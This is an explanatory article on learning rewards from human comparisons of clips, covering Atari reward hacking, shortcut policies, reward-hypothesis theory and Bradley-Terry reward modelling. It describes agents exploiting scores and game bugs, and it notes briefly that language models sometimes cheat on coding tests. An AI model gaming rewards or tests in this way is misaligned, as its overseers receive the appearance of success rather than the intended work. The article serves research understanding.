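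The Atari game Kangaroo has a similar problem. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey. Delfosse and colleagues report that punching monkeys earns more in total than rescuing the joey, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. With an extra reward for moving towards the joey, their agents completed the level. They blame the game's reward for the punching, but the agents with the extra reward also scored more points, 4,050 against 2,777, so the agents without it can't have been maximizing their score.

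In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) found two strange ways of scoring in this game. They trained their agents with an *evolution strategy* rather than DQN. This method makes hundreds of randomly altered copies of a network, has each one play a game, and moves the weights towards those of the best scorers. In one solution, the agent gathers some points and then stops trying to complete the level. It waits until an enemy is right beside it and jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies, which earns enough points for an extra life, and the agent starts again.

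The other solution exploits a bug. The agent finishes the first level and then hops around, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers couldn't determine, the game doesn't move on to the second level. Instead, the platforms start to blink and the score climbs to nearly a million, compared with a human reference score of 13,455. The trick worked in only 8 of 30 test games, which differed only in their starting conditions.

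Both problems come from the scoring, since the game really does award that many points for jumping off with an enemy or triggering the bug. The policy itself fell short only in the 22 games where it failed to trigger the bug. The definition of an episode also matters. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let each episode run through all the lives, so that the agent could learn strategies spanning several of them. The 2015 DQN's episodes ended at each lost life, so it would not have learned the value of trading a life for points that earn another.

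This behaviour is usually called *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward in ways that the people who set the reward did not want. It also occurs without game scores, as when agents exploit errors in a learned reward or language models cheat on coding tests, which they sometimes do.

### The Pong shortcut

An agent can also play well for the wrong reason. Delfosse and colleagues built agents called SCoBots, whose decisions a person can read. A SCoBot lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations such as the vertical distance between two of them, and passes these to a decision tree that picks the move. In Pong, the tree relied on the distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

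This works because the computer opponent follows the ball up and down with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the height of the opponent's paddle was 99.6% correlated with the height of the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may well be the more reliable guide.

To check whether ordinary deep networks did the same, the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing. Both kinds of agent then did no better than random play. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so they did not reveal this problem. Delfosse and colleagues call the problem previously unknown, though *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already found strong signs of it. Agents in that study often won 21 points against the opponent they trained with, which always tracked the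 ball. Against a human, or an opponent that tracked the ball only some of the time, they did no better than random.

The problem here was the learned policy. The score correctly measures what a Pong player should do, which is win points. But watching the opponent's paddle won about as many points in training as watching the ball would have, so the reward did not favor watching the ball. The researchers fixed this without changing the reward, by removing the opponent from the list of objects. The new agents scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play with the opponent hidden.

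In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in many more games. They altered the emulator's memory while a game ran, mostly in ways that should make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. The table shows how DQN, trained for 200 million frames on each original game, scored on some of the altered games without further training.

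| Game | Change | Original score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 | −15 |
| Freeway | All cars stop | 27 | 0 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball turn red | 123 | 4 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move three pixels to the right | 4,173 | 475 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 | 19 |

The researchers also had about 130 people play 15 of the games and one variation of each. In 13 of the 15, the average human score was higher on the variation. Participants always played the variation second, so practice probably accounts for some of the improvement, but practice doesn't explain DQN's failure to get a chicken across a road of stationary cars. The Kangaroo result also supports the earlier diagnosis of that game. With nothing to punch, an agent that had scored nearly 10,000 points did not climb to the joey, though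 the way was safe.

Some agents failed less than others. IMPALA, which uses a larger network and a different learning method, dropped only from 9 to 6 in Pong and did slightly better in Freeway with the cars stopped, but its scores fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games. Blüml and colleagues conclude that reward alone, without the right built-in assumptions and tests, won't produce agents that understand their task. At the very least, a good training score can't distinguish between two policies that behave differently only in situations absent from training.

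### The reward hypothesis

The faulty scores in CoastRunners and Kangaroo could be replaced with better ones. A more basic question is whether a suitable reward exists for every goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that one does. In his version, the quantity to maximise is the expected sum of rewards.

The hypothesis is trivially true in one sense. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if the goal is to follow a particular deterministic policy, the reward can be +1 for the action that policy would take and −1 for any other. But writing that reward requires already knowing the right action in every situation.

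A *Markov* reward, which depends on the present situation and action but not on the history, cannot express every task. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), a paper led by David Abel, considers three ways of stating a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of events. For each of the three, it shows that some tasks have no Markov reward that expresses them. It also gives efficient algorithms that construct such a reward when one exists and report when none does.

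A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms and goes left (L) or right (R) in each. Going the same way both times is acceptable and switching sides is not. Nothing in the second room shows which way the agent went in the first. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards in the two rooms, then

$$\left[r_1(L) + r_2(L)\right] + \left[r_1(R) + r_2(R)\right] = \left[r_1(L) + r_2(R)\right] + \left[r_1(R) + r_2(L)\right]$$

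The left side adds up the returns of the two acceptable policies, and the right side adds up those of the two unacceptable ones. The two sums are equal and no policy can exceed the maximum return, so if both acceptable policies earn the maximum, both unacceptable ones must earn it too. So no choice of rewards singles out the acceptable policies. Rewards can single them out if the agent can observe a record of the first choice and the reward can depend on that record.

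*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) works out exactly when a reward can express three common kinds of task: tasks that balance several objectives, tasks where the risk of a bad outcome matters as well as the average, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do, such as always being able to return to where it started.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), by Michael Bowling and colleagues, starts from preferences between possible outcomes and asks what those preferences must be like for a reward to capture them. The answer is that they must obey five axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice under uncertainty:

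- For any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Mixing the same third outcome into both options, with the same probability, doesn't change which is better.
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth concerns time. Roughly, putting the same event before two possible futures may shrink the difference between them by a discount, but can't change which is better. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* reaches a related result, that a plain sum of rewards can represent preferences only if they meet an extra additivity condition.

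These axioms exclude some attitudes that people hold. Abel and colleagues stress that a reward can't express a goal in which two outcomes can't be compared, or in which one consideration always outweighs another. For example, someone training a real robot to do backflips might refuse to accept even a tiny chance of injuring a bystander for a better flip, which breaks the axiom about gambles. A large penalty for injuries approximates this view, but a better flip would still outweigh the penalty if the improvement were large enough or the chance of injury small enough.

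The axioms are probably safe to assume when judging the form of a simulated backflip, since most people could say which of two flips is better and nobody gets hurt. So a suitable reward may well exist, but none of these results gives a formula for it, and the person judging the flips can't write one down either.

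## What is missing when no reward is given, and the case for asking people to compare

A reinforcement learning agent can lack a usable reward because the reward exists but is hidden from it, because nobody knows how to write one, or because the one somebody wrote encourages the wrong behaviour. The main reason to ask people to compare clips is that nobody knows how to write a reward for some tasks. But researchers have mostly tested the idea on tasks with hidden rewards, where they can measure how well it works.

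### Hidden, unwritten and wrong rewards

Atari games keep score whether or not the agent sees it, so Christiano and colleagues could create tasks without a reward by withholding the score. They also withheld the reward in eight simulated robot tasks that came with reward formulas. In the Atari games, they blanked out the score on the screen, along with the count of enemy ships in Beam Rider and the speedometer in Enduro, so that the networks had to learn from the action. Nobody would hide a working reward outside an experiment, but doing so in one also lets a program that reads the hidden reward stand in for a person.

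Christiano and colleagues give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks with no known reward. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors, and it isn't clear what calculation on camera images and joint angles would measure how clean a table is. A task can also have a score for a different goal. Enduro awards points for overtaking, but they also trained an agent to drive level with the other cars. When no score measured the goal, they described it in ordinary language and judged the agent by watching it. Good results on Atari games with the score hidden from the agent are therefore only indirect evidence about tasks such as scrambling an egg or doing a backflip, because somebody had already written a program to compute the Atari scores.

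A wrong reward, like the score in CoastRunners, is the hardest of these problems to notice. The agent still receives rewards and its average rises, so training looks healthy until somebody watches the boat. An engineer who can't express the real goal will usually write a reward for something close to it, so a missing reward easily becomes a wrong one. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's public account of the 2017 work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) warn that getting the goal even slightly wrong could lead to undesirable or dangerous behaviour.

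### What DQN learns from a constant reward

With no reward available, a programmer still has to put some number into DQN's target. The obvious choice is 0, which leaves

$$y = 0 + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Suppose the Q-values are stored in a table and their largest absolute value is $M$. If every reward is 0, no Q-value can be larger in absolute value than $\gamma M$ after one round of updates, or $\gamma^n M$ after $n$ rounds. With γ = 0.99 and $M$ = 2, this bound is 0.73 after 100 rounds and about 0.0001 after 1,000. Every Q-value shrinks toward 0, leaving the agent no reason to prefer any action. A neural network's Q-values aren't guaranteed to shrink this way, but its targets don't favour any action either, so any preference it shows is left over from its random starting weights.

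A reward of 1 at every step looks equally uninformative. If the episode never ends, the return is

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99} = 100$$

whatever the agent does, so all actions are again equal. But if the agent can die, and dies after 10 steps, its return is only

$$\frac{1 - 0.99^{10}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 9.6$$

The difference arises because DQN's target after a final step is just $r$. For an agent that otherwise survives forever, a safe move has a target of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, while a fatal move has a target of 1.

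| Reward at every step | Return if the episode never ends | Return if the agent dies after 10 steps | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | 100 | 9.6 | To stay alive |
| −1 | −100 | −9.6 | To die quickly |

The reward is the same on every screen, so the agent learns that dying is bad only from where the episodes end. This matters for learned rewards because comparisons between clips of equal length show only which clip deserves more reward. Adding 5 to the reward at every step would leave those comparisons unchanged, but in a game with episode endings it could turn an agent that seeks death into one that avoids it.

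### How a game reveals its goal

In many games, staying alive is most of what a player has to do. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that a reward of +1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score in Breakout. The player survives by returning the ball, which then breaks bricks. An experiment that hides the score but still signals the end of each episode may therefore reveal much of the goal.

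Burda and colleagues removed both. When their agent died, the game restarted, but the learning algorithm treated the first screen of the new game as the next screen of the same game. They trained agents on 48 Atari games using only *curiosity*, a reward the program generates for itself. One network turns each screen into a short list of numbers, called features. Another predicts the next screen's features from the current screen and the chosen action. The reward is the squared error of that prediction, so the agent gets more reward when the prediction is less accurate. As the predictor improves, familiar situations give less reward, and the agent has to find less familiar ones to get more.

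The researchers recorded the game score but never used it in training. Agents using one type of feature scored higher than random play in 75% of the games, and agents using another did so in 70%. In Breakout, each broken brick makes the pattern on the screen more complicated and harder to predict, while losing the last life brings back the familiar intact wall, which is easy to predict. The curious agent therefore kept the ball in play and scored points as a by-product. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at leading players towards new things, so an agent that seeks novelty often raises its score too.

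Beating random play is a low standard, though, and in a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents could do worse than random. Curiosity can also lead agents away from a task's usual goal. When a curious agent controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies kept getting longer until the emulator began cycling through background colours and stopped responding. A simulated four-legged robot learned something like walking. The task's usual reward measures progress along a track, but this robot was free to move in any direction and had no information about where people wanted it to go.

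Christiano and colleagues had already taken precautions against this kind of leak. Their Atari agents received no signal when they lost a life or finished a game. In the robot tasks, where falling over normally ends the episode, they replaced the ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn about like any other part of the reward. When a program supplied the comparisons, they did the same for every Atari game except Pong. The exception makes sense, since a penalty for endings in Pong would punish winning as much as losing. With these changes, the agents had to learn that dying was bad from the feedback.

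### What each substitute asks of people

The most direct substitute for a missing reward is a hand-written approximation. Writing one requires someone who knows both the task and how learning algorithms exploit formulas. Yu, Wu and Ke (2025), in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, say this is difficult because a reward must both define the best behaviour and guide the agent towards it. They add that experts tend to judge each action separately when they write a reward, but the agent maximises the total reward over a whole run.

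Instead of writing a formula for the reward, a person can demonstrate the task. In *imitation learning*, the agent copies what the person did in each situation. This requires someone who can do the task, and Ibarz and colleagues note that an agent trained only to imitate can't do much better than its teacher. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour would be the best available, then trains an agent on that reward. The demonstration alone doesn't determine the reward. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag observe in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) that a constant reward makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. The program therefore needs an extra condition, such as requiring the person's actions to beat the alternatives by some margin.

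Both methods fail when nobody can provide the demonstration. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's. The problem is worse for the swarms of small robots that Akrour and colleagues were working on. A person may know what the swarm should achieve, but can't act as one of its robots and usually doesn't know what each robot should do.

Rating an agent live takes less skill. In TAMER, a method that W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a trainer watches the agent and signals "good" or "bad" as it acts. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to screen images and tested it on Atari Bowling. Nine trainers each rated an agent for 15 minutes, typically giving about 1,000 signals. A neural network learned to predict the rating for each action, and the agent always took the action with the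 highest prediction. The agent thus used the predicted rating as a Q-value rather than a reward. It never added up future ratings, because the method assumes that the trainer has already considered an action's consequences.

With live ratings, it is hard to tell which action the trainer meant. Trainers tended to wait until the pins had fallen to give a rating, two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. Deep TAMER therefore applied each rating to everything the agent had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, about 76 steps at the game's 20 steps a second. Judging a whole clip avoids this guesswork about timing, but it still doesn't show which moment in the clip led to the judgment.

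The larger problem is cost. Deep TAMER works quickly because a sensible throw in Bowling takes little learning. The 2017 Atari agents trained for 50 million steps at 15 steps a second, so a person rating them throughout would have to watch

$$\frac{50{,}000{,}000}{15 \times 3{,}600} \approx 926 \text{ hours}$$

of play for one game, or about 23 working weeks of 40 hours. Christiano and colleagues put five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage at about $36, and a day of computing at about $25. At the same wage, 926 hours would cost roughly $6,700.

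Curiosity, by contrast, requires no human time. Ibarz and colleagues distinguish such reward-free learning from their own work because it replaces the reward with a fixed objective instead of finding out what a person wants. Burda and colleagues tested curiosity in a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the farthest one. An agent trained only on that reward never found it, while an agent that was also given curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. They then showed a well-known weakness of curiosity by putting a television in the maze and giving the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Because the random channels stayed surprising, learning slowed drastically, though some agents did eventually reach the goal consistently.

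To compare clips, a person only has to watch two and choose one. In the main Atari experiments, people made 5,500 comparisons per game. Each comparison showed two 25-step clips, so people saw at most 275,000 steps, or about 0.55% of the agent's training. This took five hours of video instead of 926. People could watch so little because a reward model fitted to their answers rated the other 99.45%. The reduction is useful only if those ratings are good.

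### Learning from preferences before 2017

The idea of learning from preferences was already several years old. In Akrour and colleagues' 2011 method, a robot shows an expert a complete run, and the expert ranks it against earlier ones. A program uses the rankings to estimate how good any run is, then searches for a new policy that scores well on this estimate and differs from the previous ones. The robot demonstrates that policy next. In a simulated maze, the robot reached the far end after 39 demonstrations on average. It needed 140 when the program used the expert's rankings directly instead of the learned estimate.

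Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, reduced the number of questions by choosing each new run for how useful the expert's answer was likely to be. The expert said only whether the new run was better than the best so far, which is one bit of information. They tested the method on driving an underpowered car up a hill and on setting drug doses in a simulated cancer treatment. After about 15 rankings, it matched inverse reinforcement learning, which had started with an expert's demonstration.

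Two other groups published related methods in 2012. In *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) observe that numerical feedback is often unavailable, or that researchers make it up because the algorithms need it. Their method learns to rank the actions available in each situation, much as a chess commentator might say one move was better than another without scoring either.

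Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli came closest to the 2017 format in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. They showed the expert two short clips instead of whole runs because they considered short clips easier to assess. Most clips lasted 10 steps, and those of a simulated bicycle lasted 300, which was still only a few seconds of riding. Their program kept a range of candidate policies that fitted the answers so far. To choose a question, it could draw two candidates at random and ask about a situation in which they behaved differently.

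Work from this period had not yet shown that the approach could handle a task like Atari with real people answering. Programs supplied the preferences in both of Akrour and colleagues' papers and in Wilson and colleagues' experiments. In the cancer problem, for example, the program preferred whichever treatment ended with the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity. The learned models were simple. Akrour and colleagues described a run by the share of time the robot spent in each of a set of sensor and motor states, and they calculated the run's value as a weighted sum of those shares. This kept the number of questions low but discarded the order of events. Wilson and colleagues used hand-designed features, and the two clips being compared had to begin in the same situation, which required a simulator that could be set to any state.

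Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they follow the same basic approach as Akrour's group and ask questions in a way similar to Wilson's. They replaced the weighted sums with deep networks that read the screen, used clips from whatever situations the agent happened to reach, and hired contractors to judge them. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, but the clips were so short that this took less than ten times as much human time.

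### The argument in four premises

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works when people can only recognise the desired behaviour, that non-experts can use, that scales to large problems and that needs little feedback. The argument that comparisons provide such a method rests on four premises:

1. People can recognise some goals that they can neither write down as a reward nor demonstrate.
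2. People compare clips more consistently than they score them.
3. A model fitted to a small number of comparisons gives sensible rewards for the rest of the agent's experience.
4. An agent that maximises the model's reward does what people wanted.

If the first premise is false for some task, comparisons may still work, but there is a simpler way to train the agent. If the second is false, a researcher can keep the reward model and ask for scores instead of comparisons. If either of the other two is false, the problem is more serious, because the agent learns the wrong thing.

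### Recognising a goal without being able to write or demonstrate it

The Bowling experiment supports part of the first premise. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that outscored them. The agents' average passed the trainers' average after seven minutes of training, and passed a professional games tester's score after 15. The trainers were evidently better at telling a good throw from a bad one than at bowling, though each had played only two recorded games and they were hardly experts. The experiment therefore shows that people can judge better than they can demonstrate, but because Bowling has a score, it does not test goals that nobody can write down.

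The backflip fits the full premise better. It has no obvious formula, and Leike and colleagues report that it took about 900 judgments to teach. A patient engineer might still find a formula by rewarding backward rotation and an upright landing, watching what the robot did and patching the reward. The argument would still hold, because an hour of choosing between clips takes less skill than repeated patching and is less likely to leave a loophole.

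Newer methods also let people write down more goals. Yu and colleagues replace the reward with tests of a whole run. Some tests are pass or fail and define success, while others return a number that helps the agent improve. A program uses the results to decide which of two runs is closer to passing every test, and a model learns from these comparisons much as it would from a person's. On a standard set of simulated control tasks, the method matched or beat hand-written rewards. Yu and colleagues also cite studies in which language models designed better reward functions than people did, though the models still needed human knowledge of the task and a lot of feedback from training runs.

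This is a good reason to try writing tests before hiring people to watch clips, but it doesn't refute the premise, because a test still has to measure something. A program can check whether a robot turned all the way over and landed on its foot. It is harder to test whether the flip looked graceful, and writing a test for "the table is tidy" may mean reproducing almost as much judgment as a person would use.

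Another objection is that people can't always tell whether an agent has met a goal. The standard robot tasks penalise the agent for using large forces at its joints. Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because a person watching a video can't see force. Yu and colleagues also worry that relying on human judgment may limit an agent to behaviour that people understand. The force penalty is easy to compute, so a designer could add it to a learned reward. But comparisons don't help with goals that neither a formula nor a viewer can assess.

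### Comparing and scoring

Suppose a person scores backflips from 1 to 10. A clip in which the robot merely leaves the ground might earn a 6 early in training but a 2 an hour later, after the person has seen several complete flips. The person is using the scale differently, even though their taste hasn't changed. If they are asked which of two clips is better, they don't have to remember how they used the scale before.

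Christiano and colleagues say they used comparisons mainly for this kind of consistency. They found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially for the robot tasks and for new behaviours such as the backflip. They report this from experience and give no figures for how often people contradicted themselves under either method.

"Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" tests comparisons against numerical scores, but with answers supplied by a program. One reward model learned from comparisons and another from the exact true reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because rewards there vary widely in size and a network has trouble predicting their exact values. On Atari, where the rewards were clipped, neither format was reliably better across games. A program doesn't get tired or change its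 scale, so the experiment shows which format is easier for a network to learn from, but doesn't test whether people are more consistent when they compare clips than when they score them.

Comparisons can also be wrong. Wilson and colleagues note that similar clips are hard to judge correctly, which is one reason they asked about policies that behaved very differently. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag later designed a method, in *Interactive Robot Education*, to cope with experts who make mistakes or lose interest. The 2017 interface let people declare a tie or say that they couldn't tell, and the reward model allowed for a certain rate of random answers. These measures limit the damage from random errors but do little about a bias that everyone shares, such as a liking for flashy movement, because people can consistently choose the wrong clip.

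A comparison also doesn't record how much better the preferred clip is. In Ms. Pac-Man, a person would prefer a clip of the player eating a ghost worth 1,600 points to one of the player eating a single pellet, but would make the same choice if the ghost were worth only 200. A score could record the difference, if people gave scores reliably. For tasks where the size of the reward matters, choosing comparisons over scores therefore gives up information in exchange for consistency. The premise that people compare more consistently than they score is plausible for backflips, but the 2017 paper supports it more with the researchers' impressions than with measurements.

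### Questions for experiment

Reasoning about human judgment cannot show whether a reward model generalises. The model is fitted to a small sample of clips, many from early in training, and then has to rate the play of an agent that keeps changing. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, report that this is still a problem, and that reward models fitted to few comparisons tend to overfit, meaning they match the judged clips but do badly on others. On two tasks with a simulated walking robot, the learned rewards bunched towards the middle of the range and missed much of the true pattern. Their remedy is to learn about the environment from recordings without rewards or judgments, and only then use the comparisons to identify the task.

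Even a reward model that is accurate on ordinary play may not be safe to maximise, since the agent will learn to do whatever the model overrates. Leike and colleagues describe a Pong agent whose human feedback stopped early in training. It learned to hit the ball back and forth rather than win or lose a point. The reward model had to predict rewards for situations that no person had judged, and it overestimated the reward for long rallies.

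## How comparisons between clips become a reward

A2C and DQN need a numerical reward at every step, but a comparison records only which of two clips a person preferred. Christiano and colleagues connect the two with a formula that takes any set of rewards and gives the probability that a person would pick each clip. Training then adjusts the rewards so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices people actually made.

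The reward model in the Atari work is a neural network that receives four stacked frames, as the agent does. It has four convolutional layers and a layer of 64 units, and it outputs a predicted reward for each step. The sum of these outputs over a clip's 25 steps is the clip's predicted total reward.

### From rewards to choices

The formula is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Suppose every item has a positive strength $w$, and the odds of choosing item 1 over item 2 are $w_1$ to $w_2$. An item three times as strong as its rival then wins three comparisons out of four. In general,

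$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{w_1}{w_1 + w_2}$$

where $1 \succ 2$ means that the person prefers item 1. Rewards can be negative but strengths can't, so Christiano and colleagues take the exponential of each clip's predicted sum as its strength. If the two sums are $R_1$ and $R_2$, then

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the sums. It is 0.5 when the sums are equal, and each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.72. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

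Suppose the reward model predicts sums of 2.0 and 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.5}} \approx 0.82$$

According to this formula, people almost never pick the worse clip when the gap is large. In practice somebody who looks away or presses the wrong key can make a mistake on any pair, however obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers go to each clip, so the probability becomes

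$$P_e = 0.9 \times 0.82 + 0.05 \approx 0.79$$

With this correction, the predicted probability always stays between 0.05 and 0.95.

### Fitting the rewards

The best rewards are the ones that make the recorded choices most probable. If people judge each pair independently, the probability of all the choices is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, which training then minimises:

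$$L = -\sum \left[\mu_1 \ln P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln P(2 \succ 1)\right]$$

The sum runs over all the comparisons. The pair $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ is (1, 0) if the person preferred clip 1 and (0, 1) if the person preferred clip 2. The formula is the *cross-entropy loss*, which is also standard for training image classifiers. The reward model is in effect a classifier that uses the rewards to predict which clip a person will choose.

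The table shows the loss for predicted sums of 2.0 and 0.5 under each possible answer. The push is the size of the gradient. A positive push raises $R_1$ and lowers $R_2$ by equal amounts, and a negative one does the opposite.

| Answer | Loss | Push | Loss with 10% random answers | Push with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 is better | 0.20 | +0.18 | 0.24 | +0.17 |
| Clip 2 is better | 1.70 | −0.82 | 1.54 | −0.63 |
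| Equal | 0.95 | −0.32 | 0.89 | −0.23 |

Under the plain formula, the more surprising an answer is, the more it changes the reward model. The correction matters most when the model is confident. If the two clips' predicted reward sums differ by 10 and the person picks the clip with the lower sum, the gradient with respect to that gap has a size of almost 1 under the plain formula but only about 0.0008 under the corrected one, so the answer is effectively treated as a mistake. This protects the model from careless answers, but it also means the model barely learns when the person was right and its prediction was badly wrong.

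A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, (0.5, 0.5), and training on it moves the two clips' reward sums closer together. The program discards pairs that the person couldn't compare. Both rules are additions to the Bradley-Terry model, which only covers preferring one clip to the other. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) uses a choice model that gives "equal" and "incomparable" their own probabilities, and shows that this model reduces to Bradley-Terry when both probabilities are zero.

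The loss for a tie can't fall below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, even if the model predicts equal total rewards for the two clips. Ibarz and colleagues found that the lowest possible average loss was high in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because two clips without any points were labeled a tie in the synthetic data. The loss is a poor guide to whether the rewards are useful. In Enduro it stayed at more than four times its lowest possible value, yet the agent learned to play well. Enduro awards points continuously according to the car's speed, so clips that were almost identical received different synthetic preferences. The reward model failed to learn those distinctions but learned that crashes were bad.

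### From 25 steps to one

The person judges a clip's 25 steps together and doesn't indicate which of them mattered. The clip's sum weights every step equally, so the gradient pushes all 25 predicted rewards by the same amount. If the person prefers clip 1 in the example above, the gradient pushes the predicted reward for each of its steps by +0.18, including steps where nothing happened.

The useful steps stand out because the same network also rates the losing clip. Imagine a simplified reward model for Pong that stores just two numbers, $x$ for any step with the ball in flight and $y$ for the step when the agent scores. Both start at 0. Clip A has 24 steps of flight and one point, and clip B has 25 steps of flight. The model gives each clip a probability of 0.5. When the person picks A, every step in A gets a push of +0.5 and every step in B gets −0.5. In total,

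$$x: \; 24 \times 0.5 - 25 \times 0.5 = -0.5, \qquad y: \; +0.5$$

The flight steps nearly cancel and the scoring step gains, after one comparison.

A real network receives 25 different screens and can assign reward to the wrong ones. A clip that shows the ball speeding past the opponent's paddle nearly always shows the resulting point too, so the model could place the reward slightly early and still predict most choices correctly. Only a clip that ends between the two events would reveal the error. Ibarz and colleagues found that learned rewards matched the true reward better over 1,000 steps than over 25, which suggests that the totals were about right but the timing was less accurate. In some games, an agent can exploit badly timed rewards.

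The formula also applies no discount within a clip, so reward on the first step counts as much as reward on the last. Christiano and colleagues note that they could have used a discount or estimated one from people's answers.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the number of comparisons needed to learn from judgments of whole clips depends on how well the data covers individual situations and actions, not on how well it covers whole sequences of them. Learning therefore doesn't require examples of a huge number of possible clips, even though six joystick moves allow about $3 \times 10^{19}$ ways to play 25 steps of Pong.

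### Constants, scale and size

Adding a constant $c$ to every step's reward raises both sums by $25c$ and leaves the gap between them the same, so comparisons of equal-length clips can't reveal the constant. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a grid where each step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal. If 2 is added to every reward, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. In their experiments on grids like this, rewards fitted to summed clips did catastrophically badly until the researchers added a workaround. Christiano and colleagues hid the ends of episodes from the agent, so the constant was harmless in their experiments, and they shifted the predicted rewards to an average of 0.

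The scale of the rewards does affect the predictions. Doubling every reward in the earlier example widens the gap from 1.5 to 3 and raises the probability from 0.82 to 0.95. The scale reflects how consistently people choose, not how much the outcome matters. If a program supplies the answers without error, larger rewards always fit a little better, and only the penalty on large network weights stops them from growing.

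Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it does affect training. A2C gives the agent a small bonus for keeping its actions varied, which outweighs the learned rewards if they are tiny and has little effect if they are huge. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the predicted rewards to a standard deviation of 0.05 in Atari and 1 in the robot tasks. The Atari value let them keep the training settings that worked with the real score. Ibarz and colleagues also used 0.05, chosen by experiment, and reapplied it every 100,000 agent steps because training was unstable at the wrong scale.

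Rescaling can't restore the relative sizes of rewards if the comparisons didn't capture them. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a reward of 10 against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100. The model can learn the difference only if its training data happens to include pairs that link the two through rewards in between. Clips containing several events help, since preferring one ghost in Ms. Pac-Man to four pellets shows that a ghost is worth more than four pellets. But even if the player ate a pellet on every step, a clip could hold only 25 pellets, which together are worth less than the most valuable ghosts. Comparisons with pellets alone therefore can't distinguish a ghost worth 1,600 points from one worth 800.

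Ibarz and colleagues saw a failure of this kind in Seaquest. Collecting all the divers and bringing them to the surface earns far more than shooting enemies, but the learned reward didn't capture how much more, so their agents never learned to surface. The missing episode endings also contributed, because an agent that stayed underwater gained more reward from the extra time shooting than it lost from the penalty when the game ended.

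### What unlimited comparisons could reveal

A larger budget solves only some of these problems. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask what a learner could work out from each type of feedback with infinite data. A reward is *identifiable* from some feedback if no other reward could have produced it. If several rewards could have produced it, the ambiguity is harmless only when they all lead to the same behaviour.

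They prove that if people make mistakes exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, comparisons between clips of every possible length determine the reward completely, except for events that can't happen in that environment. The proof relies on unusual comparisons, such as a single step against an empty clip. The rewards in an empty clip sum to 0, so the share of people who prefer the step is enough to calculate its reward, including the constant. The 2017 experiments used only clips of equal length, so the constant remains ambiguous there despite this result.

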